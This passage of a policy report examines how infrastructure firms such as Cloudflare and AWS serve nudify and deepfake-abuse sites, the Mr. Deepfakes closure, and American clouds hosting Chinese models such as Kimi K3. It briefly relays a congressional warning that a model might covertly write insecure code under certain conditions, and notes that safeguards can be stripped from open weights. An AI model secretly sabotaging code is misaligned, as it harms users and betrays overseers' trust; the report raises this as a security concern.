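The offence also applies to acts abroad by British nationals and companies. It is less certain to cover an American company that stores a model in Virginia, and American law is more permissive about the images themselves. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person. The ruling is narrow and wouldn't protect someone who distributes such images. But it means a provider can't assume that every image such a model makes, let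 alone the model itself, is illegal to possess in the United States.

The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face were mostly of adults, so another part of the Act is more relevant to them. Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make or supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. The Home Office published guidance for the police on this section on 15 October 2026. The offence fits a nudify tool better than a LoRA of an actress's face, which can also produce ordinary portraits. A prosecutor would probably have to show why the uploader supplied the LoRA. A file name like "Test model" would be little evidence of the purpose, but the sample images on the archivists' website might help to show it.

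## Amazon and Cloudflare as providers to nudify services

Many nudify services use the same infrastructure companies as model hubs, including Amazon and especially Cloudflare. A customer uploads a photograph of a real person and gets back a fake nude picture or a pornographic video. The service runs the model, so the customer doesn't need a graphics card or any skill. Unlike hubs, which give away weights that people can use for many things, a nudify service normally keeps its weights and sells one kind of output.

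Nudify services are the clearest test of how far a provider's neutrality should go, because they usually advertise their purpose. A provider that stored LLaMA, or a LoRA called "Test model", had to guess how people would use the file. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, studied 31 nudify tools. The domain names of 13 contained "undress", and two more contained "nudify" or "nudifier", so a provider could have identified nearly half of them by domain name alone.

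The services have a possible lawful use, since an adult can upload their own picture or a consenting partner's. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online abuse, describes articles that recommend the best apps for undressing women and then add that ethical users need permission. But the services' own marketing uses the phrases "any woman" and "ex-girlfriends". Some nudify bots on the messaging app Telegram require consent in their terms, but ISD found none with a way to check it. Consenting adults seem unlikely to account for much of this trade.

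Cole (2026) points out in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that publishing AI-generated sexual images of someone without their consent is a federal crime in the United States. But a service that gives a picture to one customer has arguably not published it. Although Britain's new offence covers supplying the tool that generates intimate images, Cloudflare's rule for pass-through services depends mainly on what is illegal in the United States.

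### Indicator's count of 85 sites

In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, released a study of 85 nudify websites. The researcher Santiago Lakatos was the lead author and worked with Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis. They reviewed each site by hand and collected more data from outside analytics services. They estimated that the sites earn up to $36 million a year, and believed this was the first estimate of the industry's turnover.

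That figure is an upper estimate for businesses that publish no accounts, but it is plausible. ISD later found a nudify site that claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to affiliates, who are paid for bringing in customers. The top commission rate was 40%, so if the claim is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million on the site, though over an unknown period.

Lakatos inspected the sites' source code, which suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of the 85. Google's sign-in button worked on 53 of them.

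A page's source code lists the addresses from which a browser fetches pictures, scripts and fonts. If some of those addresses belong to Amazon or Cloudflare, that company probably stores or delivers part of the site, but possibly only a small part. Cloudflare delivers a public library of common scripts that any site can load without being a customer, and a chat window bought from another firm may run on Amazon's machines. The method can also miss a provider, because Cloudflare's proxy hides a site's origin host. Amazon could therefore be storing sites on which only Cloudflare is visible. The figure of 62 also combines hosting with delivery, for which Cloudflare has very different rules.

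The most important supplier may not appear in a site's web page code. When a customer uploads a photograph, the site's server can pass it to a rented machine that runs the model, and the customer's browser never contacts that machine. OctoML did this job for Civitai. A company in that role could see the pictures and stop them, but a count of the companies that deliver web pages doesn't identify it.

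Later in 2025 Indicator looked up ten leading nudify sites on BuiltWith, which records the technologies websites use. Five used Cloudflare, and six let customers log in with a Google account. Together the ten sites had more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits to its main address, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

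### ISD's map of 181 sites

ISD's study, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to fund, is larger and explains its method in more detail. The researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", followed links from the sites they found, and collected more links from social media posts. They then checked by hand that each site could make sexualised images. By March 2026 they had 181 sites, which together had averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month since December. The visitor figure is a modelled estimate from Similarweb, which had no data for 21 of the sites, and it presumably counts a person once for each site they visit.

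The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits between December and February, or about 54 million a month. That is five times what Indicator reported for its ten sites in October. ISD's broader definition is a likely reason, since two months of growth can hardly explain the gap. ISD included face-swappers, video generators, photo editors and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, and some of the busiest sites may be of this kind. The fashion industry uses clothes-changing tools for ordinary work. A provider that dropped all 181 sites would therefore probably cut off some general tools whose operators had failed to prevent abuse, along with the many sites built for abuse.

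To identify the suppliers, ISD ran an automated survey of the sites' registration records, DNS entries, security certificates and HTTP headers (technical details a server sends with each page). It got successful responses from 154 sites. These records are better evidence than source code because DNS entries and headers show whose network handles requests for the site. ISD also examined 28 of the busier sites by hand.

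ISD found Cloudflare's CDN and DDoS protection on 104 nudify sites, about 58% of its sample. Another 28 used Vercel, which hosts the parts of websites that visitors see, so about three-quarters relied on one of the two. Namecheap had registered 65 of the domain names. Google had issued the certificates for 58% of the sites also, probably because Cloudflare often gets its customers' certificates from Google, so Google's role may be smaller than that figure suggests. Amazon isn't on ISD's list of main providers, though it could still host sites behind Cloudflare.

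A third study, published in September 2026, looked at websites that display fake sexual images, whether or not they also make them. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale started with 400 web addresses and found 88 sites with such images, of which 38 were dedicated to them. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that, for those 38 sites, Cloudflare accounted for 33 of 43 identifications of a hosting provider and 34 of 54 identifications of a content delivery provider. Cloudflare's two counts are so close that the tools used to identify providers may often have mistaken its proxy for the host.

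| Study | Sites | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, July 2025 | 85 nudify sites | Source code | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62 |
| Indicator, late 2025 | Ten leading nudify sites | BuiltWith | Cloudflare on five |
| ISD, March 2026 | 181 sites that can make sexualised images | DNS, headers and other records | Cloudflare on 104 |
| Morgan and colleagues, February to March 2026 | 38 sites dedicated to fake sexual images | Web-analysis tools | Cloudflare in 34 of 39 DNS identifications |

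Whatever the exact share, nudify sites use Cloudflare far more than websites in general, of which a little over a fifth used it in 2022. Cloudflare's proxy is useful to these sites because it hides the origin host from anyone who wants to complain to that host, so their heavy use of Cloudflare doesn't show that the company courts them.

### How operators come back

ISD concludes that a few companies could disrupt much of the industry, but operators would quickly move to other providers. Most of the sites use the same modern web software, which lets an operator put a copy online at a new address soon after losing the old one.

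Many operators also run several sites. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that shared a favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. Others had the same contact email, and the terms of service confirmed a common owner in three cases. ISD also counts a shared IP address as evidence of common ownership, but this is weaker evidence for the ten domains that shared one at Vercel, because unrelated customers of a hosting company can have the same address. The overall pattern is still convincing, and it means that an operator who loses one site often has another already running.

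The owners of nudify sites are hard to find. Privacy services hid the registration details of 144 domains. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in Belize and at a residential address in Norwich, England, and its terms specified Estonian law. If a provider bans such a customer, the customer may soon return under another name.

Operators also prepare ways for customers to find the replacement. Telegram bots often include instructions for what to do if the platform removes them, with links to backup bots or the service's website. Puglielli and Craanen found that new tools use the names of defunct ones in their advertising. One used the line "remember Deepnude?", referring to an app that its creator withdrew in June 2019, the day after an article about it appeared. In the following week, mentions of "deepnude requests" on a 4chan board peaked at 4,705. When the British MP Maria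 Miller called for a ban on another app in 2021, Google searches for it rose. That app has since closed, but an identical replacement is operating.

About half of the visits to ISD's ten busiest sites were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark or followed a link that Similarweb couldn't trace. An operator who switches from Cloudflare to another CDN keeps the address and most of these visitors, but one who loses the domain name has to win them back. Namecheap could therefore probably harm these sites more than Cloudflare could by withdrawing its services, as the Daily Stormer's history also suggests.

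Pressure on hosted services also doesn't affect people who run models themselves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake sexual images on 4chan, found that the open-weight Stable Diffusion family produced 42.4% of the images and that Wan, a video model, produced 66.5% of the videos. Users also share versions tuned for sexual content, which are hard to remove from the internet permanently. Closing the nudify sites would still matter, because most of their customers presumably use them to avoid setting up a model.

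### What the companies answered and did

Cloudflare did not respond when Cole asked about the September 2026 study, but its answer to an earlier complaint shows how it sees its role. Lawyers for victims of GirlsDoPorn, a company that tricked women into appearing in pornography, wrote to Cloudflare about sites that carried the videos. According to Vice, Cloudflare replied that it had no control over the sites' content and could not alter or remove it.

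That answer doesn't suit nudify services, because their critics object to the whole business, not particular files, and Cloudflare can stop serving a business.

Neither Amazon nor Cloudflare seems to have announced that it dropped any nudify site because of these studies. They may have closed some accounts quietly, as AWS's terms would arguably allow, and an outsider would notice only that a site had moved. But Cloudflare was still serving 104 of the sites in ISD's study eight months after Lakatos published his count, so it had not cut off nudify sites generally.

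According to Novaknown, Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025 gives a figure of zero for domains that the company dropped by its own choice. The report counts terminations over child sexual abuse material separately, and there were 1,475 of those. The period ended before Indicator's study came out, so the zero doesn't reflect any response to it. The 1,475 terminations show that Cloudflare drops customers fairly often when the material is plainly illegal.

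This ground could cover some nudify sites as well. In a Save the Children survey that Lakatos cites, one in five young people in Spain said someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were under 18. ISD saw posts on X promoting a nudify tool under pictures of a visibly underage girl. A service that accepts any photograph will almost certainly produce sexual images of children. Cloudflare could act on that under its existing rules, but it would need evidence against a particular site, and researchers can't lawfully produce that evidence by uploading a child's photograph. ISD's staff refused to generate any images.

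ISD writes that nothing suggests the infrastructure companies know that nudify tools use their services. This seems too generous to Cloudflare, which may not know about each site but has had ample opportunity to learn that it serves this industry. The Christian Post reported that in 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, put Cloudflare on its annual "Dirty Dozen" list, partly for supporting sites with deepfake pornography tools. Indicator published its findings the following year.

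Google did reply to Cole about the September study, saying that it has strict policies against such content but couldn't investigate without a list of the domains. Asking for a list is fair when a study gives only totals, but not having one would be a poor excuse for never looking, since a company can search its own customer records for names containing "undress".

Lawsuits have put little pressure on Cloudflare. In *Cloudflare Defeats Lawsuit Over Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) on Facebook*, the law professor Eric Goldman describes a case the company won. He is unsure whether one definition of the platforms that must deal with such images might include Cloudflare as a host. A duty to remove images would do little about nudify services anyway, because they deliver each picture to a customer and may display nothing that a victim could report.

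Other companies have been quicker to act. In 2024 WIRED found Google's sign-in on 16 nudify sites, and after its reporters asked questions, Discord and Apple closed developer accounts connected to some of the sites, according to Novaknown. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women, and both stores deleted most of them. ISD could still find nudify apps there in March, but by June the same searches returned nothing. App stores review what they list and have never claimed to be neutral carriers, so they had less need to justify removing apps.

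Prosecutors have also closed sites themselves. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reported in September that District Attorney Alvin Bragg had seized 12 sites with fake sexual images of 1,200 people. Cloudflare has said it prefers this legal process, which spares providers from deciding whether to cut off a site. But 12 sites is few compared with the 88 that Morgan and her colleagues found in six weeks.

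Mantzarlis argues that technology companies should have stopped serving nudify sites once it was clear that the sites had no use except abuse. His late-2025 article in Indicator attributes the sites' steady traffic partly to companies that keep providing services, often at a profit. Cutting off these sites is easier to justify than other removals because a provider doesn't have to predict how people will use a file or judge a political opinion, and a mistake would do the public very little harm.

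Cloudflare's usual defences are weaker for nudify services than for a forum. Its comparison with a fire brigade at most justifies continuing to block DDoS attacks. Cloudflare could still argue that courts and legislatures should decide, and that governments would use any exception as a precedent. But "a service that undresses people without their consent" is much harder to apply to a human rights group than "lawless" was.

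Mantzarlis's rule is difficult to apply to the general editing tools in ISD's sample because they have other uses. A provider could ask the operators of those tools to add safeguards, and cut off only those that refused. It wouldn't need to take that step with the more obvious nudify sites.

### The closure of Mr. Deepfakes

Mr. Deepfakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025, apparently after losing a provider. It was a video-sharing site, not a nudify service. Users uploaded and watched fake sexual videos, mostly of celebrities, and discussed them in its forums. The site paid the creators in cryptocurrency, according to The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*.

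In a notice on the Mr. Deepfakes homepage on Monday 5 May, the site's operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. They said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a relaunch would be fake, according to the text in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The videos and forums were already gone when 404 Media published *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*.

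Two days later, the investigative group Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish outlets identified a Canadian pharmacist as a major figure behind the site. They had asked him for comment shortly before the notice went up, and Bellingcat (2025) inferred from this timing that the closure seemed related to the investigation. Congress had also passed the Take It Down Act, the federal law against publishing such images, about a week before the notice.

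The notice didn't name the provider, and no company seems to have publicly taken responsibility. If the notice was accurate, the provider was probably the origin host, since losing a CDN, DDoS protection or a registrar leaves the files intact. The host may have dropped the site after hearing about the investigation. But the only account comes from the site's operators, who had good reasons to close anyway once reporters had found one of them, and blaming a supplier would have been less embarrassing. Both explanations could be partly true. The closure is therefore poor evidence that a provider can permanently shut down a site by withdrawing service.

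Mr. Deepfakes seems to have stayed closed. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), written in September 2026, 16 months after the site closed, still lists it among those that had been shut down or seized. Kiwi Farms and Parler both came back within about five weeks, but Kiwi Farms had an already publicly known owner who was willing to rebuild, and AWS had promised to preserve Parler's data. Mr. Deepfakes had, by its own account, lost its archive, and one of its central figures had been publicly identified.

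Shultz writes that the people who make deepfakes have since moved to less visible places. He could also still find 47 pages about European politicians from one large deepfake site through Google more than a month after the site was seized.

The closure had no visible effect on the nudify business. Traffic to Indicator's ten leading sites was slightly higher in October 2025 than in the spring. Nudify services would also recover from a loss of data more easily than Mr. Deepfakes, which depended on a large collection of videos. A nudify service can reopen with a copy of its model, a machine to run it on and a new web page.

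## Kimi K3 and US clouds' hosting of Chinese models, 2026

Kimi K3, a language model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched on 17 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. Hardly anyone who downloads the weights can run a model that large. Most users therefore depend on a cloud company, unlike a nudify service, which can reopen on one rented machine because image models are fairly small. By August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they would earn from running Kimi K3.

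### Accusations in July, talks in August

Moonshot called K3 the largest open model in the world, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, rated K3 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Within a week, American officials accused Moonshot of theft. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese firms that secretly copied American models with sanctions and placement on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export technology to anyone on that list. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Kratsios did not object to open models or to distillation as such. In a post that appears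 in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, he wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem".

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. That responds to the claim that distillation explains K3's performance, but it doesn't quite address whether Moonshot distilled Fable at all. Kratsios relied on information the government holds, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Officials also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026), but Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying it.

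Even if the distillation charge is true, it is a weaker reason for a storage company to remove K3 than Meta's claim to the leaked LLaMA files was for removing those. The LLaMA files were Meta's own weights, while Moonshot produced K3's weights, allegedly in part from another model's answers. Anthropic's terms bind people who open accounts with Anthropic, not a cloud company that later stores K3 for somebody else. Amazon and Google have their own reason to care, since both are large investors in Anthropic.

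Microsoft, Google and Amazon were willing to talk to Moonshot anyway. Reuters reported on 26 August (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, The Jerusalem Post) that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three clouds. Its sources said the talks were at an early stage and the two sides still disagreed about the split, access to data and how to audit usage. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment, and no signed agreement with any of them seems to have been made public by early December 2026.

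Customers of the big clouds didn't have to wait for an agreement to use K3. By 30 July, eight days after Kratsios made his accusation, Microsoft's customers could use it on Foundry, the company's catalogue of AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Access was through Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for others.

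### Why an open model still needs a cloud

The weights of K3 are 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes (TB) at one byte each. Rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte, which can hold only 16 different values, cuts the total to 1.4 TB. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in the memory attached to its AI chips. The last two rows of the table give the smallest number of chips with enough memory for the weights alone.

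| | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, and memory for the weights | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Size compared with Llama 3 70B | About 20 times | About 10 times |
| Download at 100 megabits a second | 62 hours | 31 hours |
| Data-centre chips with 288 GB of memory | 10 | 5 |
| Gaming cards with 32 GB of memory | 88 | 44 |

The real numbers are higher, because the model needs more memory for the text it is working on. This text can run to about a million tokens, or pieces of words, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*. The numbers also rise because data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight.

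K3's design reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed. It is a "mixture of experts": much of the model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and only some of them are used for each token. K3 uses 16 of 896, or one in 56. The next token may need a different 16, so a fast service has to keep all 896 in memory. A hobbyist could keep most of them on a disk and load them when needed, but the answers would come very slowly.

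Storing K3 is easy by comparison. Even the larger version fits on one ordinary disk, and at the nine cents a gigabyte that AWS charged in 2023, sending somebody the smaller version would cost a distributor $126. Keeping a server running is the expensive part. A company that rents eight chips at a hypothetical $5 an hour each pays $28,800 for a 30-day month, however many questions its staff ask the model. A cloud company can load the weights once, serve hundreds of customers from the same chips and charge each customer for what it uses. Large customers can still rent the machines themselves, and HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* explains how to do this on AWS servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

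If the large American clouds all refused to run K3, most of their customers could still download it, but few could run it themselves. They would have to find a foreign cloud or a smaller American one, or use Moonshot's own online service. By contrast, the smallest LLaMA model soon ran on ordinary computers, so anyone who got the leaked files could do without a provider, and Civitai could replace OctoML with gamers' graphics cards.

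### The provider as seller

AWS and Microsoft were selling Chinese models well before K3. AWS added DeepSeek-R1 to Bedrock, its service for running AI models, in March 2025. In February 2026 it added six more Chinese models, from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM). In *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), AWS calls them "the most capable open weights models available today", praise that storage companies don't give their customers' files.

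AWS also chose the models in Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* describes Bedrock's catalogue of nearly 100 models as a "curated selection". S3 accepts any file that AWS's terms don't prohibit, so AWS needs a reason to remove one. AWS can leave a model out of Bedrock without explanation, but because it selects the models there, it can't disclaim responsibility for one by saying that it serves everyone.

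When strangers downloaded LLaMA from R2, Cloudflare paid for the delivery and earned almost nothing. By contrast, according to AWS's *Kimi K2.5*, AWS charges for that model per token, and more for a faster tier, so it earns money each time the model answers. Under the terms Moonshot wanted for K3, Moonshot would receive up to 30% of what customers spent and the cloud company would keep the rest. Both would then profit from heavier use, including harmful use that nobody had noticed.

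A company that runs a model can also filter its output, as OctoML did with Civitai's images. AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* promotes Bedrock's "robust guardrails" alongside the Chinese model. AWS can't apply these filters to a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs at home.

Cloudflare is now in a similar position. Its Workers AI service began running Llama 2 with Meta's permission in 2023 and now also runs Kimi and GLM models. Cloudflare has compared itself to a telephone company, but that comparison was already strained for a CDN and doesn't fit Workers AI, where Cloudflare selects the models and generates the answers. In October 2026 Cloudflare published a statement on national choice of models. By then it was selling both American and Chinese models, so it had a commercial interest in the question.

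A seller can still be neutral about a model's country of origin. It could put every model through the same safety tests and sell the ones that pass. This is a more modest commitment than serving every lawful customer, but a seller with a curated catalogue can keep it.

A cloud company can also sell a model without hosting it, as Microsoft does with K3. Microsoft handles the purchase and billing, but the model runs on Fireworks' machines. Microsoft labels K3 a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns customers that their data will leave its systems. It had already offered an earlier Moonshot model in the same catalogue as "direct from Azure" (Savage, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking Now in Microsoft Foundry*), and it added another in April 2026, three months before K3 came out (Savage, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K2.6 in Microsoft Foundry*).

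The change may be due to politics, Moonshot's demand for a share of revenue, or a shortage of chips. The arrangement gives Microsoft less control over the model's answers than it would have if it ran the model on its own machines. Customers who buy through Microsoft because they trust it with their data also get less protection than they might expect.

### Three different refusals

People who want American clouds to "stop hosting" Chinese models could mean several things, partly because "hosting" covers both storing a model and running it. They may want a provider to remove the model from its sales catalogue, refuse to store the weights, or refuse to do business with the developer.

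| The provider's decision | Who loses something | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling K3 | Customers who pay for it by the token | Renting machines from the same provider and running the weights on them |
| Refuse to store K3's weights | Customers who keep or run their own copy there | Using another provider that stores or sells K3 |
| Refuse Moonshot as a customer | Moonshot, which loses any machines, sales listing or revenue there | Everyone else can still use the published weights, even on that provider's machines |

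Taking K3 out of the catalogue is the easiest of these, because the provider knows exactly which model it is removing and customers lose no files. A customer that has built a product on the model may still need time to replace it. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system but could switch away from most of its others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

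A ban on storing the weights would be much harder to enforce, because companies modify these models and keep them in private accounts. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. To find such models, a storage company would have to open its customers' files, and a modified model's hash wouldn't match the original's. The ban would also affect companies that use the model for ordinary tasks such as summarising support calls.

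Refusing the developer as a customer is a separate matter, because an AWS customer can run K3 without Moonshot having an AWS account. AWS says, for example about MiniMax's models, that Bedrock runs entirely on AWS infrastructure and that it doesn't share customers' content with model developers. A revenue-sharing deal would create a closer relationship between AWS and Moonshot, and the audits Moonshot wants could make that promise harder to keep unless they covered only token counts. Moonshot has already had at least one direct relationship with AWS, which has listed it as a vendor on the AWS marketplace, where Moonshot negotiates prices with buyers itself.

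The Entity List applies mainly to dealings with the developer. The Trump administration considered adding several Chinese AI labs to it in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, but Zhipu's case suggests that this is too strong. AWS added two of Zhipu's GLM models to Bedrock a year after the company was listed in January 2025. Running weights that a company has already published evidently doesn't count as exporting anything to it. Paying that company a share of the revenue, or renting chips to it, would carry more legal risk, and a cautious cloud company might drop the models to be safe.

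### What the government has asked of hosts

As of early December 2026, the US government had not banned American cloud providers from storing, running or selling Chinese models, but officials had considered several measures that would have come close to a ban.

| Measure | What happened | Effect on American hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Order making hosts liable for security breaches (2025) | Considered, never issued | Would have applied to them directly |
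| DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List | A panel approved it; in June 2026 the administration was holding off | Would have limited dealings with those firms |
| White House AI framework (August 2026) | Adopted, but not published | None for models already released |
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian systems (October 2026) | Ordered | Limits sales to those agencies, not to other customers |
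| Rule on remote access to chips (November 2026) | In force | Limits Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad |
| Disclosure of Chinese models by American companies (November 2026) | Under discussion | Would discourage their customers |

The 2025 draft order would have mattered most. According to Axios' sources, it would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No company can honestly guarantee the security of a large language model, American or Chinese, so the order would have worked as a ban for any company that took it seriously. AWS normally caps its liability to a customer at a year's payments, but under the order, a breach at one bank could have cost AWS far more than it earned from the model.

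The draft order's reach would have depended on how it defined a host. If the definition included storage, Amazon might have been liable for every Chinese model on Hugging Face. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked the draft, along with an Entity List proposal and a planned security advisory. Axios reported in July that the idea of a ban was gaining support again because some of those officials had left the government.

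The August framework, by contrast, is a voluntary arrangement in which developers let the government examine their closed models before release. It explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that officials were still negotiating separately over access to Chinese models. The framework therefore gives American clouds some reassurance, but the government could still restrict Chinese models.

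*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributed the Entity List delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. The same wish may explain the disclosure plan. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (The Jerusalem Post) reported that the plan would require a company such as Airbnb to state on its website that it uses a Chinese model. Officials hoped to discourage companies from using Chinese models without imposing a new restriction that would anger industry or China.

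The November rule concerns AI developers' access to chips and data centres. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule also requires extra licences for chip sales to five countries, including Thailand, where American officials say Moonshot got access to advanced Nvidia chips. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the extra licence requirement, as IANS reported in *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The rule could make the next Kimi model harder to train, but it doesn't stop an American cloud from running the current one for an American customer.

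Informal pressure may still work. A source told Axios that procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public criticism were already pushing companies away from Chinese models. Amazon dropped WikiLeaks after Senator Lieberman called for the site to go offline, but the company would probably lose more by dropping Chinese models that it advertises to its customers.

### The case against a ban

American start-ups use Chinese models because they are cheap, good and easy to modify. A ban would make them buy from OpenAI or Anthropic, or use weaker open models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House from outside, wrote that the leading closed labs, which he called a duopoly, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said such labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five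 months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios he had not been part of any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models.

Sacks's profession gives him an interest in cheap models for start-ups, just as OpenAI has an interest in fewer competitors. But the strongest support for his argument comes from people who want restrictions. After a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China accepted in joint findings of 20 November that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. Congress has been working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the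 risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If that works, a ban would hurt start-ups less than it would today.

The start-ups can also argue that hosting in the United States makes the models safer to use. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. If US clouds stopped hosting K3, a company determined to use it might turn to Moonshot's own service, where that risk is much greater.

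### The security case for restrictions

The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, since a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

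The comparison is partly right. Cursor's users could not have known they were relying on a Chinese model, and the chairmen's proposal for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, would help with that. But DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, while a telephone company could not replace its masts that quickly. Dependence may become a bigger problem with future versions, because Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms with the developer, though customers would keep the weights they already have in either case.

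It is harder to dismiss the committees' warning that ordinary tests may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. For example, a coding model might write subtly insecure software only under certain conditions. Running the model in Virginia would not prevent this, and a cloud company's filters might not catch it. This risk is a good reason to keep such models out of power grids and sensitive government work, as the chairmen propose, but a rather weak reason to keep them out of Airbnb's customer support.

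Hacking is another concern. An American AI developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can remove the safeguards from the public weights for a few thousand dollars. They also cite the hacking of several South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But in July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly found K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other leading models.

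Refusing to store or sell these models in the United States would probably do little to stop an attacker like the one in South Korea, who could get the weights elsewhere and rent a machine in another country. It might even help such attackers hide, because if they run a model through an American cloud, a provider that monitors for misuse has a chance to notice what they are doing and close the account.

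A cloud company that believed the theft charge could take the narrower step of refusing to share revenue with Moonshot. If Moonshot did copy Fable, a deal that paid it up to 30% of the clouds' K3 revenue would reward it for doing so. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so American companies can use open Chinese models without financing their developers. Moonshot might respond by refusing the cloud company permission to sell K3. The cloud company's customers could still run the weights on machines they rent from it, unless Moonshot's licence required them to pay as well.

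## Whether a provider should drop a model hub: the arguments compared across the cases

As far as the public record shows, no company that stores or delivers files has cut off a large model hub. Anyone arguing about whether one should has to reason from cases involving smaller hubs, single files and sites unrelated to AI.

| Case | What the provider did | Ground it gave | Who applied pressure | Warning | What happened afterwards |
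|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | AWS ended hosting | No rights to the cables; risk of injury | A US senator | Little or none | Back within hours on other servers |
| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Cloudflare ended protection and DNS | The site claimed Cloudflare as an ally | Activists and hackers | None known | New protection in two days, then repeated loss of domain names |
| 8chan, 2019 | Cloudflare ended protection | Lawless by design | Press and public | Hours | Back after three months, much smaller |
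| Parler, 2021 | AWS suspended hosting | Failure to remove incitement | AWS staff, among others | Weeks of complaints, then about a day | Back after 36 days |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Cloudflare blocked it | Emergency threat to life | A victim's campaign | None known | Back after 24 days, later at half its former activity |
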